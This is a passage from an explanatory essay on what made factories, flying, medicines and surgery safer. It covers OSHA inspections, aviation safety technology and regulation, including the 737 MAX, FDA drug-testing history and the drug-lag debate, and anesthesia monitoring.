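The same researchers then studied inspections by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that Congress created in 1970. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, reported that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9 percent reduction. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a review by the study's funder, Arnold Ventures, gives a smaller figure. In the analysis that the researchers had committed to in advance, which covered 13,251 workplaces, being chosen for inspection cut serious injuries by 3 percent over about four years, and a result that large would turn up by chance 7 percent of the time.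 The 3 percent probably understates the effect of an inspection, because a fifth of the chosen workplaces were never inspected and a quarter of the others were inspected later. The true effect is likely between the two figures. Each inspection cost OSHA only about $3,400.

Publicity may do more than either. OSHA began issuing press releases about violators in 2009, and Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, found that one release improved other workplaces' compliance as much as 210 inspections would have. A century earlier William Hard, a journalist who wrote about deaths in steel mills, had argued that making companies report every accident publicly would by itself do much to prevent accidents.

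### Dividing the credit

Crawford presents the dispute over what made factories safer as a dialogue between Paul the Progressive and Carla the Capitalist. Carla says that workers resisted safety measures too, that nobody knew at first which ones would work, and that safety is a luxury people buy once they are rich enough. Paul answers that American factories were still deadly in 1910, decades after Europe had changed its laws, and that managers ignored obvious measures until accidents cost them money. Carla concedes the main point, that Eastman and Hard helped bring about the new law and that "the legal reform brought about the safety departments".

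Reformers may deserve only part of the credit for workers' compensation laws. Fishback and Kantor, in *The Adoption of Workers' Compensation in the United States 1900-1930*, argue that the laws passed quickly because employers, workers and insurers all expected to gain from them. Courts and legislatures had been weakening employers' old legal defenses, and companies could no longer predict what an accident would cost. The Labor Department gives Eastman a larger role, saying her book persuaded both business and unions that compensation would prevent accidents. The two accounts are compatible if she changed what those groups thought was in their interest. Fishback also thinks her findings would probably have led to more payments even under the old law, so accidents might have become more expensive for employers without the new one.

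Engineering, including training, accounts for nearly all of the safety improvement on the factory floor. Aldrich's figure of 3.7 percent a year from 1926 to 1939 compounds to a fall of 39 percent, almost exactly the fall recorded in manufacturing. Large factories made these changes mainly because accidents were becoming more expensive, and partly because of public embarrassment. Insurers' losses prompted the changes to electrical goods. On the railroads, a mandate completed a change that the companies had begun, probably years sooner than they would have completed it themselves. Early inspectors had little measurable effect, while modern inspectors prevent a few percent of injuries in the workplaces they visit.

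Coal mining had no such bargain. Incentives seem to have made mining more dangerous, and Aldrich credits the fall in mine explosions to engineering methods that the federal Bureau of Mines developed with government funding. Even so, six more disasters killed 276 men in 1940, and federal mine inspection began the next year.

Restraint is the hardest of the four causes to measure. Eastman had blamed accidents partly on long hours and speed, and in 1907 Congress limited how long railroad crews could work, because tired men caused collisions. The factory working week also got shorter, though mostly for reasons other than safety. Aldrich removed the effect of shorter hours before estimating what safety work achieved, so his 3.7 percent excludes any injuries that shorter hours prevented. Injury rates per hour also don't reflect the simplest benefit of a shorter week, that people spend less time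 near the machines.

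## What made flying safer?

Flying has become safer over a longer period than factory work did, and by much more. Economic booms reversed some of the gains in factory safety, but an airline passenger's risk of death has roughly halved every ten years since the late 1960s. Arnold Barnett, a management scientist at MIT, measures this risk as deaths per boarding, or the chance that a passenger dies on a given flight. MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* gives the worldwide figures that he and Jan Reig Torra calculated.

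| Period | Passenger boardings per death |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

The risk fell 39-fold over the whole period. Barnett and Reig Torra counted deaths from accidents and deliberate attacks, but not the roughly 4,760 deaths from Covid-19 spread on planes, which they estimated separately.

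Deaths have risen since then. ICAO (2025), the United Nations' International Civil Aviation Organization, counted 72 deaths on scheduled flights in 2023 and 296 in 2024, and ICAO counted 387 in 2025. The 2025 figure is one death for every 12.8 million passengers, slightly worse than in 2018–2022. But 260 of the 387 died in one accident, when an Air India Boeing 787 crashed just after takeoff, and the number of fatal accidents fell from ten to four. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, defines accidents differently and counted eight fatal ones in 2025, up from seven. Its five-year average is still improving, from one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025. Because a single crash can more than double a year's deaths, two bad years aren't enough to show whether the long decline has ended.

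### What the new equipment prevented

Piston engines failed so often that airlines wanted at least four for long ocean crossings. Even then, some four-engine Boeing Stratocruisers had to land in the water, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Moments-Milestones Old Faithful*. Jet engines had fewer problems and kept improving. AirlineRatings, a trade site, puts early jet engines at 0.9 shutdowns per 1,000 flight hours and the modern GE90 at 0.001.

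Crews also flew sound aircraft into the ground, usually in cloud or darkness, which investigators call controlled flight into terrain. In 1972 an airliner descended into the Everglades while its crew worked on a landing-gear problem and did not notice that the autopilot had disconnected. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, airlines then began to install ground-proximity warning systems voluntarily, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, required them in 1974. The early systems measured the aircraft's height above the ground directly below, so they gave little warning of a steep mountain ahead. Britain's regulator, the CAA, had hoped the systems would reduce these crashes but still found them to be the largest single cause of accidents.

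In the 1990s Honeywell developed a version of the terrain warning system that looked ahead of the airplane. In December 1995 an American Airlines jet hit a ridge near Cali, Colombia, killing 159 people, and investigators urged the FAA to study the new system and require it if it worked. Two government studies found that it could have prevented at least 95 percent of the accidents they analyzed. The FAA issued a rule in 2000 and gave airlines until 2005 to comply. Potter (2006), in *Implementation of Terrain Awareness and Warning System (TAWS)*, reported that no American-registered airplane with the new system had ever had a crash like the one near Cali.

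Preventing mid-air collisions required a different device. *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) traces interest in such a device to a collision between two airliners over the Grand Canyon in the 1950s, but the first commercial units did not fly until 1990. In 1987, the year after an airliner and a small plane collided over Cerritos, California, Congress had ordered airlines to install them. Once a second, the unit sends a radio signal to nearby aircraft and uses their replies to work out their distance and height. Between 20 and 48 seconds before a predicted collision, it warns the pilot of traffic. If the danger grows, it tells the pilot to climb or descend. When both aircraft have units, they exchange data so that one climbs and the other descends.

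The rate of mid-air collisions among jet airliners fell about tenfold between 1970 and the mid-2000s, to one per 100 million flight hours. Kuchar and Drumm credit better tracking of air traffic and better procedures, and the cockpit collision-avoidance device was only one part of the improvement. The device gives no commands to climb or descend when an aircraft is close to the ground. In January 2025 a regional jet and an Army helicopter collided at about 300 feet near Washington, killing 67 people.

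Simulators made training safer. Airlines used to practice engine failures in real aircraft, and in 1967 a Delta jet crashed in New Orleans during a practice landing on reduced engines, killing 19 people, 13 of them on the ground. In a simulator, pilots can practice engine failures repeatedly without endangering anyone. They can also practice handling wind shear, a sudden change of wind that can push a landing airplane into the ground. Later, airlines had whole crews fly complete trips in simulators, which NASA researchers considered very effective for teaching them to work together.

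### Speaking up

In 1977 two jumbo jets collided on a foggy runway at Tenerife, killing 583 people. One plane's flight engineer had asked whether the other plane was still on the runway, and his captain dismissed him, according to Professional Pilot. The next year a United Airlines crew circled near Portland, Oregon, working on a landing-gear problem until the plane ran out of fuel. Airlines responded with crew resource management, which trains junior crew members to challenge the captain and captains to listen. Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm, in *The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation*, caution that the training doesn't transfer equally well between cultures.

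The best evidence that crews improved is *Pilot Error in Air Carrier Mishaps* (Baker, Qiang and colleagues, 2008), for which an experienced commercial pilot read the reports on 558 American airline mishaps from 1983 to 2002. The rate of mishaps involving pilot error fell by 40 percent, and the rate involving poor interaction among the crew fell by 68 percent. The second figure is based on small numbers, about nine mishaps in the first five years and five in the last five, when there were many more flights. The overall mishap rate did not fall, because more accidents happened to aircraft parked or leaving the gate. Baker and colleagues credit both the training and cockpit displays that helped pilots avoid bad weather and know where they were.

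Investigators supplied much of what the trainers taught. A 1974 law made the National Transportation Safety Board independent of the department that contains the FAA, so it can blame the regulator as well as the pilot or the manufacturer. It can't make rules, but it publishes the causes of accidents and makes recommendations that the FAA must answer. Passengers can see some of the results. Issues in Science and Technology's *Improving Air Safety* traces smoke detectors and floor-level lighting to a fire on an Air Canada flight that landed in Cincinnati.

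Investigators usually start work after people have died, but reporting systems let airlines address hazards earlier. In December 1974, a TWA flight hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. AOPA's *Enhanced ground proximity warning systems come of age* notes that the aircraft had no ground-proximity warning. Its crew also didn't know that a United crew had nearly hit the same mountain about six weeks earlier. The United crew had told their company, which warned its own pilots but not TWA's.

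In 1976 NASA began collecting such reports from everyone. Pilots had been reluctant to confess to the FAA, which could punish them, so NASA removed the names, and the FAA agreed not to penalize most unintentional violations that pilots reported promptly. Airlines later set up their own programs on similar terms. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) describes a crew who landed on a taxiway by mistake in 2017 and reported themselves. They explained that they could see only the taxiway's lights because a flooded electrical box had put out the runway lights. If the crew had expected a fine, investigators might never have learned this.

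### Keeping aircraft on the ground

Aviation also has a long record of restraint, most clearly in groundings. The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, broke up in the air off Italy in January 1954. Its operator stopped flying the type, made dozens of changes, and resumed flights in March. The grounding had ended before anyone knew the cause, so it did not prevent another Comet from breaking up about two weeks later. This time the British government withdrew the type's certificate. Engineers put a whole fuselage in a water tank and raised and lowered the pressure to simulate climbs and descents. It burst after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, because cracks had spread from the corners of openings in the metal skin. A redesigned Comet went into service in 1958, and other manufacturers used the findings.

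The FAA was slow to use its powers over the DC-10. In 1972 a cargo door blew out over Ontario, but the pilots were able to land. The FAA let the manufacturer fix the doors through voluntary notices to airlines instead of issuing a binding order. Two years later a door blew out on a Turkish Airlines DC-10 that lacked the complete fix, and the plane crashed near Paris, killing 346 people. The FAA did ground the DC-10 for five weeks in 1979, after an engine tore off one in Chicago and 273 people died. Investigators found that mechanics had cracked the engine's mounting by using a forklift to remove the engine and its support in one piece, a shortcut that saved time.

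Limits on twin-engine flights worked better, because regulators tied them to evidence. A rule from the piston era kept twins within 60 minutes' flying time of an airport, so that one that lost an engine could land soon. Twins crossing the Atlantic therefore had to zigzag past Iceland or Greenland.

The arithmetic shows why regulators could relax the rule. On a ten-hour flight that is never more than three hours from an airport, a twin-engine plane with 0.9 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours would lose one engine about once in 56 flights. The other would fail during the next three hours in about one in 370 of those cases, so the plane would lose both about once in 20,000 flights. At the GE90's rate, it would lose both about once in 17 billion flights. Both estimates assume that engines fail independently, which is wrong if, for example, the same bad fuel feeds both.

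In the 1980s, regulators began allowing twin-engine aircraft to fly up to 120 minutes from a suitable airport if they had backup equipment, trained crews and a record of reliable flying. They later extended the limit to 180 minutes. AOPA's *Turbine Pilot* gives the engine standard as two to five shutdowns per 100,000 hours, with stricter standards for longer distances. Boeing asked for the 777 to have the 180-minute limit from its first delivery. The FAA agreed, but European regulators held their airlines to 120 minutes for a year. More reliable engines made the longer routes possible, and the limit gave manufacturers a commercial reason to build them.

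The effect of rules on pilots' hours is harder to judge. In 2009 a regional airliner crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing 50 people, and investigators thought fatigue had probably affected the pilots. The FAA's new rule took effect in 2014 and required ten hours of rest before a shift. By then American passenger airlines had gone almost five years without another fatal crash, so the accident figures can't show how much the rule helped.

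### The 737 MAX

Since 1926, American law has required the government to approve aircraft designs and license pilots. Boeing's 737 MAX, launched in 2011 to compete with a more efficient Airbus, went through this process and still had a fatal flaw. Its bigger engines changed how the airplane handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down automatically. The software relied on one sensor at a time, though the airplane carried two. False sensor readings on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019 made the software push the nose down repeatedly. Both airplanes crashed, killing 346 people.

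A House transportation committee investigation published in 2020 found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the 737 MAX's flight-control software in a simulator, and judged that the result would have been catastrophic. Boeing still assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. It left the software out of the pilots' manual, and had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if the MAX required simulator training. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees acting on its behalf. In a 2016 company survey of those employees, 39 percent of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure.

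Although the certification law had not become weaker on paper, Boeing's schedule and sales promises affected what it told the FAA and made it harder for its employees to object. Requiring a company to pass a test does little good if the company is under pressure to pass and also runs much of the test.

The FAA had a second chance after the Lion Air crash. It estimated that, without a fix, the MAX would have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and told pilots how to respond to the fault. A second MAX crashed less than five months later. China was the first to ground the aircraft, and the FAA followed two days later, after most other regulators. American airlines could not fly it again for 20 months, until Boeing had changed the software to compare both sensors and the FAA had required simulator training.

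### How much of it was engineering?

The European manufacturer Airbus gives engineering a large share of the credit. Its *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) sorts jets by cockpit technology. The third generation, which arrived in the 1980s, has digital displays and navigation computers, and its fatal accident rate over the last ten years is 0.14 per million flights. The fourth generation, in which computers keep the pilot from commanding a dangerous maneuver, has a rate of 0.04. The types of accidents that declined also match the technology. Fatal terrain crashes were 87 percent rarer on third-generation jets than on the second, and fatal accidents in which the crew lost control were 91 percent rarer on fourth-generation jets than on the third.

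These figures probably overstate how much the equipment improved safety. Airlines flew each generation in different years, with different training and air traffic control. The fourth-generation rate is also based on fewer than ten crashes, and it excludes the crash of an Air India 787, a fourth-generation aircraft, because investigators had not determined the cause. Airbus, which sells most fourth-generation jets, also credits regulation, training and safety culture.

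Savage (1999) independently tried to sort out the causes in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States*. Accidents per departure on large American airlines fell by 5.6 percent a year in the 1960s and 8.2 percent a year in the 1970s, as jets spread and air traffic control improved. The accident rate roughly leveled off after 1980, which he attributes mainly to a lack of new technology. Passengers still kept getting safer for a while, partly because accidents became more survivable. The average accident killed 80 percent of the passengers on board in the 1950s and less than 40 percent by the 1990s.

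Small commuter airlines got new rules and new aircraft at about the same time. In the late 1970s, flying on one was at least six times as dangerous as flying on a large airline. In 1978 the FAA tightened its requirements for their pilots, maintenance and equipment. Meanwhile, turboprops went from 23 percent of the commuter fleet to 72 percent by 1994, mostly replacing piston aircraft. The accident rate fell sharply. Savage gives most of the credit to the new aircraft, though his data can't separate their effect from that of the rules.

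New technology alone is a less convincing explanation for the period after 1997, when the FAA and the industry formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team. The team studies accident and flight data, and airlines voluntarily adopt the measures it recommends. The FAA reports that the risk of death on American commercial flights fell by 83 percent from 1998 to 2008, and credits the team's work "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities", but doesn't specify how much each contributed. The trade magazine FlightGlobal likewise notes that safer landing practices and digital cockpits began to improve safety at about the same time.

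The starting point also makes the improvement in these comparisons look larger. In slides posted by NEXTOR (2019), a university aviation research group, Barnett puts the American risk at one death per 2.2 million boardings in 1994–96 and one per 127 million in 2007–15, a fall of 98 percent. The FAA had aimed for 80 percent. But Savage points out that 1994–96 had a highly unusual run of five crashes that killed everyone or almost everyone on board, so some of the fall was a return to normal luck.

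Differences between countries may be the best evidence that equipment isn't enough to make flying safe. Manufacturers sell the same jets all over the world, yet in 2018–2022 the risk of death per boarding in Barnett's least safe group of countries was 36.5 times that in the safest. Some of these countries fly older or smaller aircraft, and turboprops accounted for 71 percent of African airlines' accidents in 2025, according to IATA. But aircraft alone are unlikely to explain a gap that large, so pilots, airports, maintenance and inspectors probably account for some of it.

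Mandates mattered most in getting safety equipment into every aircraft. *Did Technology Improve Safety?*, a study of crashes into terrain, found that the situation improved after regulators required warning systems on airliners. It also found that most such crashes have involved private and other small aircraft, which the rules did not fully cover. Private flying is riskier in other ways too, so the comparison is suggestive at best. Some airlines had started buying the equipment before the law required it, but the law made the others install it.

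The effect of incentives is harder to determine, because a crash drives away an airline's customers but price competition gives it a reason to cut corners. The United States stopped controlling fares and routes after 1978, and Barnett and Higgins (1989) found in *Airline Safety* that the new jet airlines had twelve times the death risk per flight of the established ones in 1979–86. Savage estimated that deregulation caused 9 to 12 additional aviation deaths a year but saved 200 to 300 people a year by moving them from cars to airplanes, which are much safer. Crawford could fairly cite this as a case where wider use of a technology, even in a slightly more dangerous form, made people safer overall.

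### What let airlines learn

Airlines could keep improving because they fly very similar aircraft in similar ways, about 38 million times a year. A fault in one aircraft is usually present in hundreds of others, so a fix can prevent crashes that haven't happened yet. Crashes killed many people, but society could recover from them. Even after Tenerife, the deadliest accident in aviation history, investigators, airlines and passengers could carry on and apply what they learned.

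Investigators can reconstruct accidents from flight recorders, and radar records help when the recorders fail. After a collision over Überlingen, Germany, killed 71 people in 2002, they could reconstruct almost every second. Both aircraft had collision-avoidance units. A controller told the Russian crew to descend just as their unit issued an instruction to climb, and they obeyed the controller. The other crew followed their unit's instruction to descend. The software could reverse its instructions when an encounter was going wrong, but it calculated the Russian aircraft's path as if the crew were climbing as instructed, and so predicted that the aircraft would miss each other.

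Researchers then looked for the same problem in other flights. They found ten such encounters in European airspace, counting the accident, and estimated that the problem would cause a collision in Europe about once every four years. Engineers also recorded how pilots around Boston responded when the unit told them to climb. Only 13 percent responded as quickly and strongly as the software assumed, and 24 percent went the wrong way, sometimes because they could see the other aircraft and judged there was no danger. Engineers rewrote the software, and the new version, described in an FAA booklet, handles reversals better.

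The Boston engineers saw an alert to climb or descend about once every 116 flight hours, while jets collided about once every 100 million hours. Most alerts were harmless, but they gave researchers hundreds of thousands of events to study for every collision. Airlines need this kind of evidence more as crashes become rarer. The FAA's data-sharing program now covers 99 percent of American airline operations. Its analysts have used the data to find out why terrain warnings were going off when there was no danger. Pilots had learned to ignore the warnings because of these false alarms.

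Sharing is less complete elsewhere. International rules require countries to investigate accidents and report the results, but IATA found that only 63 percent of reports on accidents from 2019 to 2023 met the requirement. In Africa, which has the highest accident rate of any region, 19 percent did. The former Soviet states had the best record, 81 percent, but their accident rate in 2025 was more than twice the world's, so completing a report doesn't ensure that anyone acts on it.

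## What made medicines and surgery safer?

A harmful medicine can go unnoticed for years, because the people who take it are already ill and their doctors may blame the disease. Drug companies therefore learn less from accidents than airlines do, since a plane crash is obvious. Since 1938, American law has required drug companies to show that a new drug is safe before selling it. Congress passed that law after a mass poisoning that was easy to notice because it happened so quickly.

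In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell sulfanilamide, an early drug against bacterial infections, as a liquid. Its chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, and the company's laboratory checked the mixture's flavor, appearance and fragrance, but not whether it was poisonous. According to Ballentine's *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (1981), a few simple animal tests or a search of the medical journals would have shown that it was. The product, Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed 71 adults and 34 children, by the count in The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*.

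Selling a poisonous drug was legal. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize Massengill's drug only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it didn't. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no power to recover it. Nearly all of the FDA's 239 field inspectors and chemists went out to look for the bottles, and they recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. At the rate those six gallons killed people, the whole batch would have killed more than 4,000.

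According to FDA's *Part II*, a bill to replace the old drug law had been stuck in Congress for five years when the deaths led Congress to pass it. From 1938, a company had to prove to the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it.

### Learning how to test

Crawford points out that a law requiring tests doesn't supply the knowledge of how to do them. The 1938 law didn't specify which tests the FDA should ask for. Somebody had to work out how many animals to use, of which species, and for how long.

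FDA pharmacologists had already started on these questions because growers sprayed apple trees with lead arsenate. In 1935 the agency reorganized its pharmacology division to find out how much of the residue people could safely eat. Four of the scientists described the work in the FDA's *Oral History of the U.S. Food and Drug Administration* (1980). When they began, a researcher might give a poison to two rats and, if one died, report that dose as the one that kills half the animals.

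The group replaced this with a proper estimate of the LD50, the dose that kills half of a group of animals. They gave different doses to different groups, plotted the share that died against the dose, and read off the midpoint of the curve. The midpoint is easier to find than either end because a small increase in the dose there kills many more animals, while the dose that kills one rat in a hundred might not kill any in a given experiment. With the LD50s of two chemicals, scientists could say that one was, for example, twice as poisonous as the other.

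The pharmacologist J.W. Trevan had already developed and named the LD50 before the FDA group started, according to *The Emergence of the Dose–Response Concept in Biology and Medicine*. One of the group's four members nevertheless recalled that "there wasn't even an LD50" at the time. The group made it a routine test with help from the statistician Chester Bliss. They also fed animals small doses every day for life, because a substance that does no harm in one dose may cause cancer over many years. These studies took about two years for rats and as long as seven for dogs.

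The apple growers fought back. One whose fruit the FDA had seized complained to his congressman, and Congress barred the agency from spending money to study the toxicity of lead and arsenic, which people were eating as residues on fruit. Congress did this at about the time it was making drug companies prove to the FDA that their products were safe. It gave the question of lead and arsenic to the National Institutes of Health, where scientists thought the residues less toxic than the FDA's group did. The FDA's scientists worked until the money ran out at midnight on New Year's Eve. When they later studied the insecticide DDT, they used Army money for fear of seeming to defy the ban.

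By 1959 the FDA's scientists had published a set of guidelines that the industry called the "Bible". They recommended measuring a lethal dose in at least three species, including one that was not a rodent. If the results differed greatly between species and nobody knew which species most resembled humans, researchers should assume that people were as sensitive as the most sensitive animal. A drug that patients would take for up to a month needed a three-month study, and one for regular use needed six months of testing in dogs and a year in rats. The guidelines also recommended testing an existing drug as a new one after even a slight change.

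Long-term studies needed at least 15 to 20 rats of each sex at each dose. Even with 40 rats, researchers would have about a two-in-three chance of missing a harm that affects one rat in a hundred, so the method could rule out common dangers but not rare ones.

Crawford credits these scientists with laying some of the foundations of drug safety, but their own recollections suggest that the drug side of the agency was slow to use their work. Bert Vos said that the medical officers who reviewed new drugs consulted the pharmacologists very little at first, and Geoffrey Woodard said that the early antibiotics had "almost an embarrassingly small amount" of animal testing behind them. Makers of pesticides and food additives consulted the pharmacologists more often, some before any law required it. Dow, Union Carbide and Eastman Kodak set up toxicology laboratories with people who had learned from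 the FDA group.

### Thalidomide

A German company began selling thalidomide in the late 1950s as a sedative, and doctors also gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. It went on sale in 46 countries. According to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* (Vargesson, 2015), more than 10,000 children were born with severe malformations, most visibly of the arms and legs. The drug did this damage only if the mother took it between about 20 and 36 days after conception, when she might not have known she was pregnant.

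Thalidomide did not go on sale in the United States because an FDA medical officer, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve it. She thought the company had offered anecdotes instead of clinical evidence, and reports of nerve damage in patients worried her. Under the 1938 law, a company could start selling a drug after 60 days unless the FDA stopped it, so she had to keep objecting. Meanwhile, doctors in Germany and Australia traced birth defects to the drug. The delay protected American children partly because women in other countries were taking thalidomide first.

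But the company had given thalidomide to 1,200 American doctors without the FDA's knowledge, and 17 children were born with deformities linked to it, according to the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*. Senator Estes Kefauver, who had been holding hearings on drug prices and advertising since 1959, added provisions drafted by the FDA to his bill, and both houses passed it unanimously in October 1962. From then on, companies had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, using controlled studies on patients who had agreed to take part. They could no longer sell a drug just because the FDA had failed to act in time.

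Charles Hooper and David Henderson, quoted in Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, argue that this law would have done little or nothing to prevent the disaster. They have a point about the requirement to prove effectiveness, since thalidomide was a very effective sedative. The end of automatic approval and the consent rule were more relevant to what happened in the United States. The FDA's 1965 guidelines dealt most directly with birth defects. They required tests in two species because thalidomide deforms rabbits but not rats, according to *Protecting Children from Environmental Toxins*. The FDA's 1959 guidelines had already asked for tests in several species because species react differently to drugs, although Vargesson writes that thalidomide was the first drug to show this. The problem was more that nobody had made such testing standard for unborn animals.

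Doctors now use thalidomide to treat the blood cancer multiple myeloma and complications of leprosy, and monitor patients to make sure they aren't pregnant. The drug is just as dangerous to an embryo as before, so its safety depends on these precautions. In Brazil, some leprosy patients have shared their pills with people who didn't know the danger, and more children have been born with the deformities thalidomide causes.

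### People who die waiting

The 1962 law also delayed new drugs and, according to its critics, made them much rarer. *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021) summarizes the best-known estimate, which the economist Sam Peltzman made in 1973. Peltzman projected from earlier trends that companies would have introduced about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, but they introduced 16. The number also fell by 54 percent relative to Britain, which had no such law at the time.

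The law was meant to keep useless drugs off the market, and having fewer new drugs would be no loss if the missing ones were useless. Peltzman argued that doctors stop prescribing useless drugs once they have tried them, so if the FDA was screening these out, drugs approved after 1962 should have kept their sales better than earlier ones. They didn't, and he concluded that the law cost patients about as much as a 5 to 10 percent tax on all the drugs they bought.

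That argument assumes that doctors can tell from experience whether a drug works, but often they can't. In the 1980s many doctors gave the drugs encainide and flecainide to people who had survived heart attacks, because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which can kill. In a trial that Echt, Liebson and colleagues reported in 1991, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, against 26 of 743 on placebos. Doctors had not noticed the extra deaths, since heart patients often die anyway. The 1962 law also ordered a review of older drugs that the FDA had approved only for safety, and by 1984 the agency had judged about 1,050 of some 3,400 products ineffective. Many of those were minor combinations of existing drugs, so the figure doesn't show that most of Peltzman's missing drugs were worthless, but it suggests that useless drugs could stay on the market for a long time.

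Alex Tabarrok, an economist at George Mason University, calls the people who die while a good drug waits for approval the "invisible graveyard". Reporters can find the victims of a bad drug but not these people, so FDA officials have reason to be too cautious. Tabarrok makes this case in FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), which relies on a paper by Vahid Montazerhodjat and Andrew Lo. They calculated how strict a trial should be if its designers weighed the harm of approving a bad drug against the harm of rejecting a good one. Under the usual standard, a drug that does nothing has a 2.5 percent chance of passing a trial. For pancreatic cancer, which kills nearly all patients with advanced disease within five years, Montazerhodjat and Lo put the best figure at 27.9 percent, since these patients lose little by trying a drug that fails. For prostate cancer it was 1.2 percent, stricter than the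 usual standard.

Tabarrok adds that the cost of big trials discourages companies from developing drugs at all. He also thinks that approving a bad drug is an easier mistake to correct than rejecting a good one, because doctors go on learning about a drug after approval, while a company rarely gets a second chance with a rejected one. The heart drugs are a difficulty for this argument. Researchers corrected that mistake, but only with a controlled trial, and until then the drugs' victims were as invisible as the people who die because a good drug was delayed or never developed.

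The Covid-19 pandemic made his argument easier to see. In Marginal Revolution's *The Invisible Graveyard is Invisible No More* (2021), he noted that even mainstream commentators were criticizing the FDA for holding home tests to a standard meant for doctors' offices. Mulligan makes the less familiar point that while people waited for a vaccine, they closed schools, worked from home and canceled medical appointments, and nobody had to prove that any of this was safe or effective.

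Defenders of the FDA reply that it isn't especially slow. *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm*, a critical account, reports that the average time from the start of human testing to approval rose from seven months before 1962 to thirty by 1967, and that Europeans usually got drugs years earlier. This gap, which critics call the "drug lag", has since reversed. Pew Charitable Trusts' *FDA Reviews New Drug Applications Faster than European, Canadian Regulators* (2012) reports that 64 percent of drugs approved in both places reached American patients first. In *Review Times For New Drugs And Submission Delays*, which followed 241 drugs approved between 2014 and 2018, the FDA took a median of 9.6 months to review a drug and its European counterpart took 14.1. However, most of the differences between countries came from when companies chose to apply, and the American lead was smaller for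 drugs with a real advantage over older ones.

These comparisons answer the complaint about Europe, but not the complaint that patients die waiting for new drugs. If American and European regulators both demand years of trials, patients on both continents wait, and the comparisons show only the difference between the two waits.

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who wrote a history of the FDA, told Pharmaceutical Executive that critics ignore how flexible the agency has been with HIV and cancer drugs. Since 1992 the FDA has been able to approve some drugs on early evidence, such as a shrinking tumor, before anyone knows whether patients live longer. That year Congress also let the agency charge companies fees in return for meeting review deadlines. Mulligan cites research by the economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues, which found that the 1992 changes greatly benefited patients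 with little loss of safety. This suggests that part of the earlier delay had not protected patients.

### Surgery and sleep

American law has never required surgeons to prove that a new operation is safe before they offer it, yet surgery became much safer. Comparing surgery with medicines helps in judging how much credit drug laws deserve for making medicines safer.

Joseph Lister, a surgeon in Glasgow, began treating wounds with carbolic acid in 1865, after reading Louis Pasteur's work on microbes. Deaths after amputations in his wards fell from 16 of 35 patients to 6 of 40. The numbers are small, and other surgeons got good results with soap, clean water and clean linen, but all of these methods targeted infection. Atul Gawande, a surgeon and writer, asked in *Slow Ideas* (2013) why antisepsis took decades to spread when ether, the first widely used anesthetic, had spread around the world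 within months. Ether made operations painless for the patient and easier for the surgeon. Carbolic acid burned the surgeon's hands, and the infections it prevented would have appeared days later. As with factory guards, the person who was inconvenienced wasn't the one who benefited most.

Ether brought its own danger, because an anesthetized patient may stop breathing. During many operations, a machine or a person has to breathe for the patient. If a hose comes loose or a tube goes into the stomach instead of the windpipe, the patient can suffer brain damage within minutes. Jeffrey Cooper, an engineer at Massachusetts General Hospital, borrowed a method that psychologists had developed to study wartime pilots. He and his colleagues asked anesthetists about their mistakes and near misses. Their 1978 paper collected 359 preventable incidents, 82 percent of which involved human error.

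Hospitals then began paying attention because of malpractice costs. Anesthetists made up about 3 percent of the doctors insured through Harvard's hospitals but accounted for about 12 percent of the malpractice payments. In 1985 the Harvard hospitals adopted standards that required an anesthetist to stay in the room throughout, check blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes, and continuously monitor breathing and circulation. The American Society of Anesthesiologists adopted similar standards in 1986. It also began collecting insurers' files on finished malpractice claims, which gave researchers something like the accident reports airlines had long had.

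Pulse oximeters were spreading at the same time. These devices clip onto a finger, shine red and infrared light through it, and estimate the blood's oxygen level from how much of each is absorbed. Before then, an anesthetist might not have known a patient was short of oxygen until the patient turned blue. Tinker and colleagues (1989) read more than a thousand of the claim files and judged that better monitoring could have prevented nearly a third of the injuries.

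The Institute of Medicine's *To Err Is Human* (1999) reported that anesthesia deaths had fallen from two per 10,000 patients in the early 1980s to about one per 200,000 or 300,000. That would be at least a fortyfold improvement in under twenty years, and people still cite it as medicine's great safety success. The anesthesiologist Robert Lagasse disputed the later figure in *Anesthesia Safety: Model or Myth?* (2002). He found about one anesthesia-related death per 13,000 patients in the hospitals he studied, and argued that the Institute's figure was so low because it counted only healthy patients and only deaths that anesthesia alone had caused.

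Bainbridge and colleagues (2012) combined 87 studies from around the world, covering more than 21 million patients.

| Period | Deaths caused by anesthesia alone, per million patients |
|---|---|
| Before the 1970s | 357 |
| 1970s and 1980s | 52 |
| 1990s and 2000s | 34 |

Most of this tenfold fall came before monitoring standards could have had much effect. Better drugs, better machines and more trained specialists probably explain much of it.

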